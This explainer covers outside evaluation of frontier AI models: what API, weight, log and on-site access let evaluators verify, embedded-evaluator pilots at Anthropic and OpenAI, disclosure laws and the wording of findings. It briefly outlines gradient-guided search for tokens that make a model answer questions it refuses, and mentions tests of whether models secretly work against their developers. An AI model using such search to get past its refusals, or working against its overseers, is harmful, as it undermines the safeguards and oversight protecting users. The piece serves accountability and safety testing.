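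Token probabilities, which some APIs supply, help an evaluator measure a model's confidence. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a user needs to know how sure the model is. Asking the model for a percentage is a poor substitute, because the number it writes may not match the probability it gave the diagnosis.

Access to a version of the model without safeguards helps an evaluator distinguish ignorance from refusal. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 questions about dangerous biology and answers 15 of the other 20 correctly. Its score is 15%, but it was right 75% of the time when it answered. To find out how well it could answer the 80 questions it refused, the evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse.

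A model may have abilities that it doesn't display when tested. Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a way to look for them. If 50 worked examples raise a model's score on new chemistry problems from 5% to 60%, the model had probably learned most of the chemistry already, since 50 examples are too few to teach it. With 500,000 examples, the evaluator might have taught the skill instead of uncovering it. That result would still matter for judging the danger of theft, because a thief with the weights could fine-tune the model in the same way.

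### What the weights add

An evaluator with the weights can run the model without the provider's scaffold and measure what the scaffold adds. They can also search far more efficiently for inputs that change the model's behaviour.

Suppose an evaluator wants to find 20 tokens that, added to a request, make the model answer a question it normally refuses. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways to change just one of the 20, and an evaluator with black-box access has to try them one at a time. An evaluator with the weights can compute a gradient, which estimates in one calculation how much each change would help, and then test only the most promising ones.

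Casper and colleagues also expect that studying activations will give stronger assurance about what information a model contains, since some of it may never appear in the model's outputs.

An evaluator who has the weights still can't verify that a benchmark was absent from the training data, because a model doesn't reproduce everything it was trained on. The evaluator also can't verify that the company's servers run the same weights, unless the company adds attestation.

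### What only records and staff can show

An evaluator who has the training data can search it for a benchmark's questions. This works only if the company hands over everything, which the evaluator can partly check with arithmetic. Training a transformer takes roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in use for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. If the computing logs show 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model uses a trillion parameters per token, it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. A company that hands over only 7 trillion has some explaining to do, although it may have used some of the data twice. A benchmark of 500 questions might come to a million tokens, however, which is a ten-millionth of the total. The company could remove it without any visible effect on the sum.

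Evaluators with access to logs could settle other disputes. They could check which model answered Reflection 70B's users, and how many problems OpenAI's model tried before the company published ten proofs. But they can't recover information that nobody recorded. OpenAI's researchers didn't keep clear records of their work on First Proof, so only someone who was there could confirm how much they helped the model.

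Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to have evaluators on site. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

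### Security and trade secrets

Developers have long resisted the deeper kinds of access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that "there will always be better methods" of verifying a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more carefully that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to selected evaluators and has them publish their conclusions.

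Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. An evaluator could run any analysis on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, an arrangement they call "de facto white-box" access. The company could also have evaluators work in a secure room and bind them by contract, as firms in other audited industries do.

These safeguards protect a model's weights better than they protect the ideas behind it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the secure system limits outgoing data to a gigabyte a day, copying the model would take at least 1,000 days. But an evaluator can remember a method like "use every layer twice", so companies have to protect their methods with contracts and control over what evaluators publish. Security is therefore a weak reason to stop evaluators from working with the weights on the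 company's premises, though it is a good reason not to hand out copies. The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer, because the evidence that would convince the public may be the same information a rival wants.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to bring evaluators into their offices.

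Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms for publication. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Under these terms, METR could find out whether a Claude model reuses its layers, but Anthropic could make it remove that finding from its report.

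Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) had already rejected that comparison in September, when Anthropic's chief executive first proposed the idea. Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of secure authority is the more serious problem, because every result depends on access that the company could withdraw. Voluntary testing has already had gaps. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

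OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

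| Organisation | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Model internals, mainly to help OpenAI monitor and debug training | Internal activity of models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with test and monitoring records |
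| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning traces and selected tests |

All four projects concern alignment and safeguards. They may produce evidence about capability, but none is meant to check OpenAI's claims about what its models can do.

The terms of access also limit what the public will learn. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two reports. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

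*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December and accept no payment from OpenAI. They can request more access as they work, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. They will test at least one internal-only model, but the agreement forbids them to publish any results about it, so Transluce may learn a good deal about the model that it cannot share with the public. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

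OpenAI can also ask the organisations to delay publication. Delays matter more for reports on capability than for those on most subjects, because the model may be outdated by the time the report appears.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

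METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Different parts of this conclusion rest on quite different evidence.

| Claim | What METR had | What readers have |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Anthropic's internal benchmark data | The estimate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
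| AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Interviews and internal data | A guess that METR calls substantially uncertain |
| Faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause | Internal data on compute | METR's statement that it is confident |
| How Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety | No finding, because Anthropic dropped the planned check | Anthropic's word |

Even the first row depends on Anthropic, because the measure is the company's own index, and a correct analysis of recorded scores can't show whether the tests were run properly. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

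Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying the information could "accelerate other AI developers". On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would address the commercial objection and let someone other than METR check the evidence, but the public would still have to rely on the committee.

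METR also disclosed facts that bear on its independence. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

Inside access exposed a misleading public statement. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.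 The public statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What the law makes developers disclose

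The law already requires some disclosure, though much of it goes to officials and not to the public.

| Rule | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Architecture, parameter count, training methods and test results | The EU's AI Office, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, data summary | Main sources of training data | Everyone | Yes |
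| EU code of practice | Risk reports on the most capable models | The AI Office | Summaries, where needed |
| California's SB 53, public reports | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
| California's SB 53, internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, must also document how the system's software components fit together, where applicable. The AI Office could learn from this documentation about routers and other models behind an interface, but customers won't see it because officials must protect trade secrets.

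The public data summary covers the main datasets, the most heavily scraped websites and whether the developer trained on users' interactions. It's not detailed enough to show whether a model was trained on a particular benchmark or a particular mathematician's drafts.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. If a company's documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or by other means, including source code. On paper, this access is stronger than any METR has, because the company can't lawfully withdraw it.

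The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators for their most capable models. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and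 California exempts these summaries from its public-records law. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a company to disclose publicly how many problems a model failed before it solved a famous one.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major federal proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This arrangement would be much closer to bank supervision than METR's agreement is, because the evaluators' authority would come from the law.

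### How to word a finding

A good finding gives readers enough information to tell when it no longer applies. It names the system and version, the date, the scaffold and settings, the number of attempts and the evaluator's access, and it states what the evaluator took on trust. "GPT-6 Astra can do research mathematics" contains only the first of these, and not even the version. A better finding would be:

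In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch at maximum effort, with one query per problem, at a cost of $36. The organisers ran the test themselves, without an added scaffold. They could not inspect what OpenAI runs behind its interface, so they relied on OpenAI to serve the model it named.

Someone who had inspected OpenAI's servers during the test could replace the last sentence with what they saw. Michaelov and colleagues point out that even an approximate model version and date help, because readers can then see when they definitely shouldn't assume the same behaviour.

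Reports of failures need equally careful wording. Four of the five AIs that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none of their 68 open problems when run in one scaffold with a budget of $300 per problem. This doesn't show that those AIs can't solve such problems under other conditions.

Evaluators with inside access should also distinguish between what they measured, what they read in company records and what staff told them. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR relied partly on an "assurance checklist" of OpenAI's answers to questions about the model, which METR couldn't check for itself. METR's Lucas Sato later said that OpenAI's review had removed some details of the checklist but that no redaction affected the conclusions, and readers need to know both facts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence,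 so that readers can see where they are relying on METR's judgment.

An evaluator may also agree with a company's conclusion without accepting its argument. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the model's public record since release supported that conclusion, but it wrote that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this".
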